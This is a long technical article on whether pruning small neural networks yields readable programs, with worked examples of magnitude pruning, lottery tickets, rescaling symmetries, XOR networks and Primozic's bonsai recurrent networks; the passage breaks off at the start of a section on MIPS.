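# Pruning Small Neural Networks to Find Readable Programs, and Where It Fails

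## What would a readable program inside a small network look like?

Pruning a neural network means deleting some of its connections, usually after training. Engineers mostly do it to save memory and computing time. Frankle and Carbin note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that pruning can remove more than 90% of the adjustable numbers in a trained network without harming its accuracy. Some researchers prune networks to understand how they work. A network trained on a simple task may have learned a procedure that a person could write down, such as a logic gate, a counter or a comparison of two numbers, and the procedure may be easier to see once most of the connections are gone.

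This hope goes back at least to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed training a network, removing the unit that mattered least, retraining, and repeating until the network amounted to a few rules. One of their test networks had to switch on in two situations: when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four of its inputs were off. After training, each of its two internal units handled one of these situations. Removing the unit for the second would leave a network that computes "A and B" and is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases. Mozer and Smolensky thought this could be worthwhile, since someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

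### Weights, units and masks

A neural network consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight, adds up the products and often adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

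A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its only memory of earlier items is a few numbers called its hidden state. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the latest item.

To delete a weight is to fix it at zero, so that the connection carries nothing. Researchers record their deletions in a mask, a list with a one for each weight they keep and a zero for each weight they delete. Multiplying the weights by the mask, entry by entry, gives the pruned network. Sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, so a network at 90% sparsity has a tenth of its weights left. (Frankle and Carbin use the word the other way round, for the share that remains.)

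### What counts as readable

Readable structure is a discrete description, such as a formula, a logic circuit or a state machine, that predicts what the network does. Finding one requires translating the trained network's numbers, which vary continuously, into the definite symbols and steps of a program.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the conversion of small recurrent networks into programs. One of their networks had learned to add two binary numbers. When they plotted its hidden states over all the training examples, the points fell into four tight clusters, which they interpreted as the four combinations of two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. Once each cluster is labeled with its pair of bits, a lookup table can replace the network. The last step is to find the shortest formula that reproduces the table. Their method produced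 fully correct Python code for 32 of 62 such tasks.

Finite-state machines are the natural target when a network reads a string of symbols. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A one switches the state, and a zero leaves it unchanged. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to extract such a machine from a recurrent network. The hidden states that the network reaches become the machine's states, the jumps that follow each symbol become its transitions, and the network's output at each hidden state becomes the machine's output.

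One reason to look for a readable program is a theorem that Casey proved in 1996. As *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts, a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that machine. But the theorem is about where the hidden states lie, and does not establish whether anyone could read the machine off the weights, which are what pruning acts on.

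Training can also make the network discrete. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a transformer (the architecture of today's language models) so that it gradually comes to make all-or-nothing choices about which values each part reads. A second procedure then translates the trained network into a program, part by part. Pruning is cruder because it only sets weights to zero, so any discreteness in the remaining network must come from something else.

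### Ten weights that find the smaller of two numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has published a network small enough to follow completely. It appears in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The task is to read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest, which in a sequence of two is the smaller number. ARC analysed a network trained on the two-number version, then used what it learned to choose ten weights by hand.

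The hand-built network is recurrent, with two ReLU units and no biases. Call the units P and N. It has two outputs, one for each position, and its answer is whichever output is larger. These are all of its weights:

| | from the current number | from P | from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| into P | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| into N | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| into the first output | none | +1 | −1 |
| into the second output | none | −1 | +1 |

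Written as formulas, each step replaces the old values of P and N with

- new P = ReLU(−P + N + current number)
- new N = ReLU(P − N − current number)

and after the last number the outputs are P − N for the first position and N − P for the second.

Let the two numbers be x₀ and x₁. Both units start at zero, so after reading x₀ the network holds P = ReLU(x₀) and N = ReLU(−x₀). P equals x₀ when x₀ is positive, N equals its absolute value when x₀ is negative, and the other unit is zero. In both cases P − N = x₀, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z. A single ReLU unit cannot hold a negative value, so the pair stores the positive and negative parts separately.

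Next the network reads x₁. The sum going into P is −P + N + x₁, which equals x₁ − x₀ because P − N = x₀. So P becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₀). The sum going into N has the opposite signs, so N becomes ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The first output is P − N, or ReLU(x₁ − x₀) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁), which equals x₁ − x₀ by the same identity as before. The second output is x₀ − x₁. If x₁ is larger, the first output is positive and the second is negative, so the network's answer is "first position", where the smaller number is. If x₀ is larger, the signs flip and the answer is "second position". The outputs tie only when the two numbers are equal, and then neither is smaller.

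When the inputs are 3 and 5, P and N go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (2, 0), and the outputs are 2 and −2. When the inputs are −1 and −4, P and N go from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (0, 3), and the outputs are −3 and 3. The network subtracts the first input from the second and checks the sign of the result. It is right on every pair of distinct numbers, which can be proved in a few lines.

None of the ten weights is zero, so by the definition above this network has a sparsity of 0%. It is still about as readable as a network can be, because it is small, its weights are round numbers, and one identity explains both steps.

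The weights can stop being round numbers without any change in the network's outputs. If we multiply every weight going into P from elsewhere by 4, divide every weight going out of P to elsewhere by 4, and leave P's connection to itself alone, P holds four times its old value at every step and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the difference. But the weights are now a mixture of 4, 1 and 0.25 with various signs, so the pattern is harder to spot. Michaud and colleagues give this kind of symmetry as the reason the weights of even a minimal trained network usually look random. They therefore transform the network into a standard form before trying to read it, and ARC likewise rescales the units of its trained networks first. The symmetry also affects pruning, because the usual rule deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and this rescaling changes which weights are smallest.

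### Why deleting weights might help

The derivation above was short because it involved only four recurrent weights. A recurrent network with 16 units has 256 recurrent weights. Each unit's new value depends on all 16 old values, which in turn depended on the 16 before them, and nobody can do those calculations in their head. If most of the weights were zero, each unit would depend on only two or three others, and a person could trace how its value was computed.

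*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a successful example from transformers trained on Python code, with most of their weights at zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes (a node is roughly one unit or one channel between units) and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its kind to the place where the string should end. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, of which the task uses 9. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a mechanism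 for counting nested brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections. They also caution that a small circuit is only a proxy for an understandable one, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits checking by hand what the parts did.

### Pruning, sparse training and isolating one task

Researchers obtain sparse networks in three different ways, and evidence about one of them often gets taken as evidence about another.

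Pruning a trained network means training it with all its weights, deleting some, and usually retraining the rest. Iterative magnitude pruning, the method behind most of the small-network results, repeats this cycle many times. The resulting network is meant to do the whole original task. The original training didn't reward the network for using few connections, so it may not contain a simple skeleton. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports on a trained image classifier that seems to have had none. Pruning made the classifier's weights more modular, with strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them. But the circuits for recognising particular classes of image were no smaller as a share of the network, and they overlapped as much as before.

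Training a network to be sparse restricts it while it is still learning, so it has to find a solution that fits within the limit. Gao and colleagues did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how readable the individual remaining weights are. They deleted a weight, recorded which passages of text the deletion affected, had a language model write a short rule describing those passages, and checked the rule on fresh text. The rule held up reliably for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same architecture, and for 15% in another sparse model. Sparse training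 therefore made a much larger share of the weights readable, but most still lacked a reliable short description. Gao and colleagues estimate that the method also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary network of similar ability.

To isolate one task by pruning, researchers leave the weights unchanged and look for the smallest part of the network that can do it. Gao and colleagues found the quotation-mark circuit this way. They trained a mask over the nodes, with a penalty for every node kept, and froze each deleted node at its average activity. When they tested the circuit, the network could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, but did it badly when only the circuit's own nodes were frozen. A circuit found this way describes one behaviour and gives little information about what else the network can do.

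Gao and colleagues' main comparison combines two of these practices. They isolated the circuits for single tasks in sparse-trained and dense models of equal overall performance, and those in the sparse-trained models were about 16 times smaller. This is good evidence for training networks to be sparse, but it doesn't show that pruning an ordinary trained network will make it readable. If anything, it is evidence against that, since the dense models went through the same isolation procedure and yielded the larger circuits.

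### Four tests for a pruned network

Suppose that someone has pruned a small network and can read what is left. How much that is worth depends on four further tests.

One test is whether the structure survives further deletion. The hand-built network would partly pass. Each of its two units has a weight to each of the two outputs, and one weight from each pair can be removed without changing any answers, leaving eight weights in total. But removing any one of the six input and recurrent weights causes wrong answers or ties across whole ranges of inputs. If a pruned network is readable at one level of sparsity but has a different structure a few deletions later, the program found in it may depend more on where the pruning stopped than on the task. *A train–prune–readout–rewrite workflow for interpretable quantum learning* (2026) proposes building this check into the method by pruning a little,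 writing the remaining computation as a formula, pruning again, and seeing which parts of the formula persist.

Another test is whether the program survives noise, meaning small random changes to the weights. An exact program depends on exact cancellation. If the weight from P to itself changes from −1 to −0.99, the hand-built network gets the pair (1, 0.998) wrong. It still gets (1, 0.9) right, because it errs only when the second number is less than half a percent below the first. The test is therefore a matter of degree. It measures how fast errors grow with the noise and whether a pruned network is more sensitive to noise than the original.

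A pruned network may also behave almost perfectly while its weights are far from those of any program a person would write. Measuring this distance requires first undoing any rescalings that don't affect the network's output, then comparing the weights with a hand-built solution or with round numbers. Michaud and colleagues, for example, round a weight to an integer only if it is already within 0.01 of one. ARC's trained network for the two-number task behaves very much like the exact program, making about one error in 13,000, but its weights may still be far from the program's.

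The last test is whether the pruned network computes its answer in the same way as the original. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, and it used nearly all of them. In each of 100 runs, their trimming procedure cut the inputs to two and left one of two simple rules: either a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. Both rules are correct, but the untrimmed network wasn't using either of them.

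Matching outputs is not enough to identify the program inside a network either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single subnetwork often allowed several incompatible interpretations of which logic gate each unit implemented.

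## How does iterative magnitude pruning choose what to delete?

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values and uses no other criterion. This takes little compute because it doesn't require testing the network without each weight, but it works well only when a weight's size roughly reflects its importance.

### The procedure

Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, describe IMP in six steps:

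1. Give the network random weights, train it briefly, and save a copy of the weights. This copy is the rewind point.
2. Train the network until its error stops falling.
3. Rank the remaining weights by absolute value and delete a fixed fraction, often 20%, from the bottom of the ranking.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values at the rewind point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.
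6. Train the final network.

A weight deleted in one round stays at zero in every later round, so a bad choice is permanent. Step 3 doesn't specify whether to rank all the weights together or layer by layer. Frankle and Carbin ranked them within each layer, and deleted connections into the outputs at half the usual rate to avoid disconnecting the outputs.

Step 4, rewinding, discards the trained values of the surviving weights, so each round passes on only the mask and the early values. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, keeps the trained values and continues training in small steps. A third method, learning-rate rewinding, also keeps the trained values but returns to the large steps used early in training. Saleem and colleagues cite earlier work by Renda and others in which fine-tuning did worse than resetting the weights, while learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as resetting.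 The larger steps may therefore matter more than the return to early values.

Saleem and colleagues found the same weakness in fine-tuning when they put an image classifier through ten rounds of pruning. They attribute it to small steps, which leave the network close to the solution the deletions just damaged, whereas rewinding lets it reach a better one nearby. But they fine-tuned for only 40 passes through the data, compared with 160 in a full training run, which could explain part of the gap.

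Someone looking for the original network's program still has a reason to prefer fine-tuning, because it starts from what that network learned. After rewinding, the network learns the task again with fewer connections and could learn a different program.

### From 432 weights to ten

If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, the number left after k rounds is the original number times 0.8ᵏ. ARC's network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers has 432 weights: 16 from the input, 256 between its 16 units and 160 into its ten outputs. On this schedule it would shrink as follows:

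| Rounds | Weights left | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 0% |
| 1 | 346 | 20% |
| 5 | 142 | 67% |
| 10 | 46 | 89% |
| 15 | 15 | 96% |
| 17 | 10 | 98% |

The last row comes from 432 × 0.8¹⁷ = 9.7. Including the final retraining, the whole schedule takes 18 training runs. The first round deletes 86 weights, and the seventeenth deletes two or three. (Ten weights would be too few for this particular task, because connecting the ten outputs would use up nearly all of them.)

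One-shot pruning makes all its deletions at once, so here it would delete 422 weights based on a single ranking. IMP ranks the weights 17 times, and between rankings the surviving weights can grow or shrink to compensate for the deleted ones.

Frankle and Carbin compared pruning in rounds with pruning all at once on XOR, deleting whole units instead of single weights. They trained 1,000 networks with ten hidden units each and pruned them to two units, which is enough to compute XOR. When they deleted two units per round, both the original network and the pruned one got all four input cases right in 91.5% of trials. When they deleted all eight units at once, both succeeded in 82.4% of trials.

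Saleem and colleagues suggest that deleting too many weights in one round raises the error so much that retraining starts from a poor position, while after deleting too few, retraining may lead back to much the same solution.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin asked why large networks train so well when much smaller ones can represent the same function. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that training succeeds when a small subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, happens to start with favourable weights. Trained on its own, that subnetwork could learn the task at least as quickly as the whole network. A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to include a winning ticket.

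To look for winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin pruned trained networks and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. If starting values matter, these small networks should learn better than small networks with fresh random weights. On XOR, only 49.1% of fresh two-unit networks learned to classify all four cases. On images of handwritten digits, pruned networks learned more slowly and were less accurate when they were given new random weights. In later work with deeper networks, resetting to the initial values failed, but resetting to values from slightly later in training worked, which is why step 1 includes some training.

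This is a hypothesis about trainability, and it makes no prediction about whether anyone can read the result. XOR shows the difference. Frankle and Carbin wrote down a two-unit solution by hand. In its simplest form, with inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the network computes

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − ½

which is positive when exactly one input is on and negative otherwise. One unit detects "a without b" and the other detects "b without a". But a two-unit network counts as a winning ticket if it learns the task from its original starting weights, whether or not its final weights look anything like this.

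There is also some direct evidence that a network can become sparser without becoming more interpretable. Saleem and colleagues describe a study in which Frankle and Bau measured the interpretability of networks at different stages of magnitude pruning. Interpretability didn't improve with pruning, and it declined only once very few weights remained and accuracy fell.

### When a small weight is unimportant

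The usual justification for deleting small weights goes back to LeCun and colleagues in 1989. At the end of training, the error is near a minimum, so a small change to one weight hardly affects it. A larger change does, by an amount that depends on how sharply the error curves upward in that weight's direction. If h is the curvature (the second derivative of the error) and the weight is w, then setting the weight to zero raises the error by roughly

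½ × h × w²

The formula treats each weight separately and assumes that the error is smooth. Ranking by absolute value uses w but ignores the curvature, h. It gives the same order as the formula if all the curvatures are equal, but deleting a small weight with a large curvature can increase the error more than deleting a large weight with a small curvature.

In *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models*, Elesedy, Kanade and Teh (2020) analyze a case where magnitude is a sound guide to which weights to delete. A linear model predicts its target by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The features are fixed functions of the input, and training adjusts only the weights. The paper's version of IMP trains the model fully, deletes the weight with the smallest magnitude, and repeats.

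Suppose every feature has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two different features is 0. Then each trained weight equals the average product of its feature and the target, so a small weight means the feature has little to do with the target. Deleting a weight w raises the mean squared error by exactly w², and the other weights don't need to change. The curvatures are all equal, so deleting the weight with the smallest magnitude raises the error least.

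Both assumptions matter. The first puts the features on the same scale. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) shows what can go wrong without it, using a model with weights of 10 and 0.1. If someone converts the second input from metres to kilometres, its values become 1,000 times smaller, and its weight must grow from 0.1 to 100 to compensate. The model makes the same predictions, but magnitude pruning would now delete the first weight instead of the second.

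The second assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. With p features, Elesedy and colleagues' argument requires correlations between features well below 1/(p − 1), which is about 0.07 for 16 features. If all the features are instead nearly identical, it hardly matters which one is pruned.

Elesedy and colleagues also proved that IMP can find the right features in noisy data. Suppose the target depends on only a few features, plus random noise. Given enough examples, IMP will probably keep every feature whose true weight is at least a chosen size γ. With 100 features scaled as above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.5, their formula shows that 266 examples are enough to keep the chance of a wrong deletion to at most 5%. Halving γ quadruples the number. The theorem doesn't cover weights smaller than γ. It also requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others, so there must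 be at least as many examples as features.

For a linear model, IMP can recover something close to a readable formula. In a neural network, the outputs of the hidden units act as the features. Training changes these outputs as well as the weights on them, units that receive the same inputs are often correlated, and the units' outputs can differ in scale.

### How rescaling can make a necessary weight look small

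Magnitude pruning can't rank the weights in the hand-built network for finding the smaller of two numbers, because all ten have size 1. Two of the four output weights can be removed and the other six weights cannot, but pruning would have to choose among all ten arbitrarily, such as by the order in which the computer stores them.

Rescaling makes matters worse. The following example is a direct calculation on ARC's weights and does not come from a published source. Rescaling unit P as before, but by a factor of 10 instead of 4, gives these weights:

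| | from the current number | from P | from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| into P | +10 | −1 | +10 |
| into N | −1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| into the first output | none | +0.1 | −1 |
| into the second output | none | −0.1 | +1 |

The outputs are unchanged, but the three weights of size 0.1, all leading out of P, are now first in line for deletion.

A 20% round deletes two weights, which must come from these three. If it removes both of P's connections to the outputs, only N can affect the answer. Because N is never negative, the network can then favour only one of the two positions or produce a tie, and retraining the remaining weights can't fix this.

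If the round instead removes P's connection to N and one of its output connections, the network ties whenever both numbers are positive and the first is larger. For 5 and 3, both units end at zero. Retraining can't fully repair this either. N now receives only the current number and its own old value, so whatever its weights, it stays at zero either when both inputs are positive or when both are negative. For those inputs, the choice between the two answers depends only on P, which is never negative.

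Pruning could have safely deleted two weights, one output connection from P and one from N. But N's output connections have size 1, so the rule would not delete them in this round.

The estimated increase in loss from deleting a weight w is proportional to h × w², where h is the curvature. Multiplying the weight by 10 divides its curvature by 100, so h × w² stays the same. Magnitude pruning uses only the size of w and leaves out h, which would have corrected for the change.

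Training may prevent such extreme scales, though, because many researchers add weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. ARC used a small amount. The hand-built network's squared weights add up to 10 and the rescaled version's to about 205, so weight decay would penalize the rescaled version much more heavily. Of all the ways to rescale this program, the one with the smallest sum has input weights of about 1.19, recurrent weights of 1 and output weights of about 0.84. Magnitude pruning would therefore delete from the four output weights first, and four of the six possible pairs are safe to delete. In this example, weight decay makes magnitude a reasonable but not fully reliable guide to what to delete.

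Another remedy is a score that rescaling doesn't affect. In their XOR experiment, Frankle and Carbin tried three ways of ranking units. The best multiplied the size of a unit's output weight by the total size of its input weights, so multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 leaves the score unchanged. With this score, 91.5% of trials ended in a correct two-unit network, compared with 83.8% when they ranked by input weights alone and 78.6% by output weights alone.

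*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes a similar correction to a score based on how much a unit's activity varies. Rescaling can put units in any order on that score, but multiplying each unit's score by the squared size of its outgoing weights prevents rescaling from changing the order.

*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes scoring single weights using whole paths through the network, along which the rescaling factors cancel. On large image classifiers, pruning by this score only matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning. Rescaling may therefore do little damage to accuracy in large trained networks, which have many spare weights, whereas a network with ten weights has almost none.

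### Testing each deletion instead

Greedy pruning is a more direct method. It tries deleting each candidate in turn, measures the damage, and removes the one whose deletion does the least. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared it with magnitude pruning on addition modulo 31, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 31. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of either 256 or 2,048 ReLU units each.

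Both methods deleted whole units from the first hidden layer, without retraining. Magnitude pruning removed units in order of the size of their outgoing weights, smallest first. At each step, greedy pruning tested every remaining unit and removed the one whose deletion raised the error on the training examples least. The measure for each method was the number of units left just before accuracy on unseen examples first fell below a threshold.

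They also varied the training. Adam and AdamW are two standard training methods that apply weight decay differently. In the "equalised" networks, every first-layer unit received a learning signal of the same strength, which made the units' outgoing weights almost equal in size. In the "decaying gain" network, each unit had an adjustable multiplier subject to weight decay, which left most units with almost no outgoing weight. The averages over five runs were:

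| Training | Units in layer | Greedy, 90% accuracy | Greedy, 95% accuracy | Magnitude, 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 256 | 59 | 70 | 88 |
| Adam, equalised | 256 | 96 | 155 | 215 |
| AdamW | 256 | 61 | 77 | 142 |
| Adam | 2,048 | 58 | 73 | 143 |
| Adam, equalised | 2,048 | 132 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Decaying gain | 2,048 | 16 | 18 | 18 |

In the large equalised network, magnitude pruning kept about ten times as many units as greedy pruning at the same accuracy, for much the same reason as in the hand-built network. When the outgoing weights are nearly equal in size, small differences decide the order of deletion, and Sager and colleagues conclude that these differences don't indicate which units the computation needs. In the decaying-gain network, the weights differ enormously in size and the two methods agree.

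Magnitude pruning can keep many more units than the task needs. It leaves 142 units in the AdamW network and 88 in the ordinary Adam network of the same width, while greedy pruning reduces them to 77 and 70. The AdamW network's outgoing weights are much closer to equal than the Adam network's, and most of its extra units remain because magnitude pruning ranked the units poorly.

These results don't carry over directly to IMP, which usually deletes single weights and retrains between rounds. Retraining could change the sizes of the weights and make later rankings more informative. But the results show that how much of a network remains after pruning depends on the training method and the deletion rule as well as the task. A large remaining network is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a complicated program.

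Greedy pruning tests every remaining candidate before each deletion, which takes a lot of computation for large networks but is practical for small ones. Taking ARC's 432-weight network down to ten weights would require about 93,000 tests, each on a network that runs almost instantly. Because the method considers one deletion at a time, it tends to keep pairs of weights that cancel each other's effects. Deleting both weights may be harmless even when deleting either one alone ruins the output.

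## When has pruning turned a small network into a program a person can read?

The clearest successes involve very small tasks, and in most of them the researchers built logic-like parts into the network before pruning it. XOR is the main case where someone pruned an ordinary network to the smallest size that could compute it.

### XOR with two hidden units

Frankle and Carbin pruned XOR networks from ten hidden units to two, which reduced the number of weights from 30 to six. They recorded whether each network classified all four input cases correctly and whether it reached zero loss, meaning that its outputs had become a hard 0 or 1. Each row below covers 1,000 trials, and the pruned columns count only trials in which the original ten-unit network had also succeeded.

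| Hidden units | Trained at this size, correct | Trained at this size, zero loss | Pruned from ten, correct | Pruned from ten, zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% | | |
| 8 | 96.8% | 87.5% | | |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% | | |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% | 91.5% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for two-unit networks at zero loss, 79.4% against 17.6%. Pruning is a good way to get a working XOR network of minimal size.

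Minimal size still doesn't determine the program. Two ReLU units can compute XOR in at least three ways, where a and b are each 0 or 1:

- ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), or "one without the other"
- ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), or "at least one, but not both"
- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), or "neither none nor both"

A person could read any of these programs off six weights, but Frankle and Carbin didn't report which ones their pruned networks had learned.

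The results support only the claim that the hidden units kept by pruning train well from their starting weights. A textbook, *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), presents the experiment as evidence for a stronger claim, that these units' starting weights already gave the right dividing lines. But Frankle and Carbin set every bias to zero at the start, so each untrained network gave the input (0, 0) an output of exactly ½, which is neither answer.

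### Bonsai networks

In a personal project described in *growing bonsai networks with rnns*, Casey Primozic trained small recurrent networks on simple logic problems, removed the weights that were almost zero and drew the rest as a graph. Primozic then worked out what the graph computed, a step that Frankle and Carbin left out. Most of these "bonsai networks" lost more than 90% of their weights.

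Primozic had changed the networks in several ways to make this possible. The most important change was to the activation function, the fixed function that a unit applies to its weighted sum. A unit that only checks whether its sum exceeds a threshold can compute 14 of the 16 two-input logic gates, as Primozic explained in an earlier post, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which is on when the two inputs are equal. Suppose that the inputs are −1 or 1 and both weights are 1. The sum is then −2, 0 or 2, and XNOR has to be on at −2, off at 0 and on again at 2. A function that only rises can't do this, but Primozic's function can. With it, one unit can compute XNOR and even a three-input rule such as "if a then b, otherwise c".

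Primozic also designed a new penalty on the weights. The usual way to make a network sparse is to add a penalty proportional to each weight's absolute value, but Primozic had little luck with it. Gates built with the new activation function need fairly large weights, and the usual penalty discourages those most. With the default settings in Primozic's code, the replacement charges a weight w approximately

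0.1 × [1 + tanh(100 × (|w| − 0.1))] + 0.001 × |w|

and averages this over all the weights. The tanh function climbs from −1 to 1, here very steeply around |w| = 0.1. A weight of 0.2 therefore costs 0.2002 and a weight of 1.5 costs 0.2015, less than 1% more. Under the usual penalty it would cost 7.5 times as much. The network pays for having a weight at all and hardly anything for its size. The small final term is there because the tanh curve is also almost flat near zero, where the weights still need a push to shrink the rest of the way.

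Finally, Primozic trained the network's initial memory values instead of setting them to zero. This made the graphs smaller and easier to understand.

### A long wait before the network became sparse

Even with these changes, the early graphs were too tangled to follow. Primozic had been stopping each run after 5 to 15 minutes, when the network's answers were already perfect. Then one run continued for several hours while Primozic was out. The penalty stayed level for thousands of training batches and then suddenly fell, while the error on the task remained almost zero. The network's behaviour was the same, but the network had become much sparser.

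Primozic compares this sudden fall to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, abruptly, begins to get unseen examples right. Primozic suspects that the training method's momentum or the randomness of small batches causes the fall, but had no data to test either idea. The shape of the penalty might be enough to cause it. A weight can shrink from 1.5 to 0.2 with almost no change in its penalty, and then nearly all of the penalty disappears as the weight passes 0.1.

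After training, Primozic tested different cut-offs by setting every weight below the cut-off to zero and running the resulting graph on random inputs for tens of thousands of steps. Primozic kept the highest cut-off that caused no errors, chose how coarsely to round the remaining weights in the same way, and then removed any units that no longer had a path to the output.

In the smallest example, the network's task was to output the previous input. Eight of its 14 weights were smaller than 0.0005 and the other six were larger than 0.49, so any cut-off in between would have produced the same mask. Primozic could safely prune by size here because training had already made the necessary weights about 1,000 times larger than the unnecessary ones.

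### Two recovered programs

One network had to output −1, −1, 1 over and over, with no input. Primozic expected it to learn a ring of three units that passed their values along. The network instead used two bits of memory. Call them A and B, starting with A true and B false. At each step, the network outputs B (true means 1 and false means −1) and then updates both bits:

- new A = XNOR(A, B)
- new B = NOT A

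| Step | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | −1 |
| 2 | false | false | −1 |
| 3 | true | true | 1 |
| 4 | true | false | −1 |

At step 4 the bits are back where they started, so the pattern repeats for ever. Two bits have four combinations, and the cycle uses three. In the fourth, A is false and B is true, and the update rules leave both unchanged, so a network in this state would output 1 for ever. A person can find this problem by reading the program, but no test of the network's outputs would find it, because the network never reaches that state from its normal starting point.

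Another network had to output 1 whenever the input was 1 and for the next two steps, whatever came in. Its memory was again two bits, with A starting true and B false. At each step it computed

- output = (NOT A) OR B OR input
- new A = NOT input
- new B = NOT (A OR input)

In these rules, A is true when the last input was −1, so NOT A means the last input was 1. B is true when the last input was −1 and the one before it was 1. The output is therefore 1 if any of the last three inputs was 1, which is exactly the task. A single unit computes the three-input gate in the first line.

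### Where the reading ran out

A third network read strings of brackets and had to output 1 whenever every open bracket had been closed. Primozic used only valid strings with at most eight levels of nesting, so an ordinary finite-state machine would need nine states, one for each depth from zero to eight. The network had two memory values. One was a counter that went down by 0.04 for an opening bracket and up by 0.04 for a closing one. The other switched between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step, and Primozic wasn't sure why the network needed it.

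The alternating value may help the network with its hardest task, telling depth 0 from depth 1, which differ by only 0.04 on the counter. This is a plausible conjecture, but nobody seems to have tested it on the network itself. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is even after an even number of brackets and odd after an odd number. A value that alternates at every step therefore tracks whether the depth is even or odd, and combining it with the counter could widen the gap between depths 0 and 1.

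Primozic also trained a larger network with three inputs. Two were bits to combine, and the third signaled when to switch to the next of four gates: XOR, AND, NOR and NAND. About half of the result was readable. One part of the graph was a four-step counter made from two signals. One cycled through low, zero, high, zero and the other through high, high, low, low, so each step had a different pair of values. The part that applied the chosen gate to the two bits included units with six inputs each, and Primozic couldn't explain how it worked. An even more ambitious network, meant to imitate a tiny processor, never learned its task.

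All the bonsai networks that Primozic read completely had at most two bits of memory.

### How much did the special parts matter?

This is one person's project, with no reported success rate. In the comments on the post, Primozic mentions rerunning the training many times to get a good starting point. Primozic also didn't remove the special parts one at a time to see which ones mattered.

Judging from the recovered programs, the special activation function made one of them shorter and wasn't strictly necessary for the other, although it may have made both easier to learn. The repeating-pattern network relies on XNOR, which would have required extra units with an ordinary activation function. The other network's three-input gate doesn't need the special function. If true is 1 and false is −1, the sum −A + B + input is −3 when the output should be −1, and at least −1 in every other case, so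 a simple threshold can tell them apart. The same is true of that network's other two gates. One reader commented that the activation function "almost feels like cheating", because the network should have discovered the useful structure by itself.

Primozic's network became sparse during training, as Gao and colleagues' transformers did, and the cut-off only removed what was already almost zero. Primozic did not use iterative magnitude pruning either.

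### Finding discrete states after training

Other researchers have recovered programs from small networks with little or no pruning. Michaud and colleagues' method, MIPS, starts by searching for the smallest recurrent network that can do a task perfectly.

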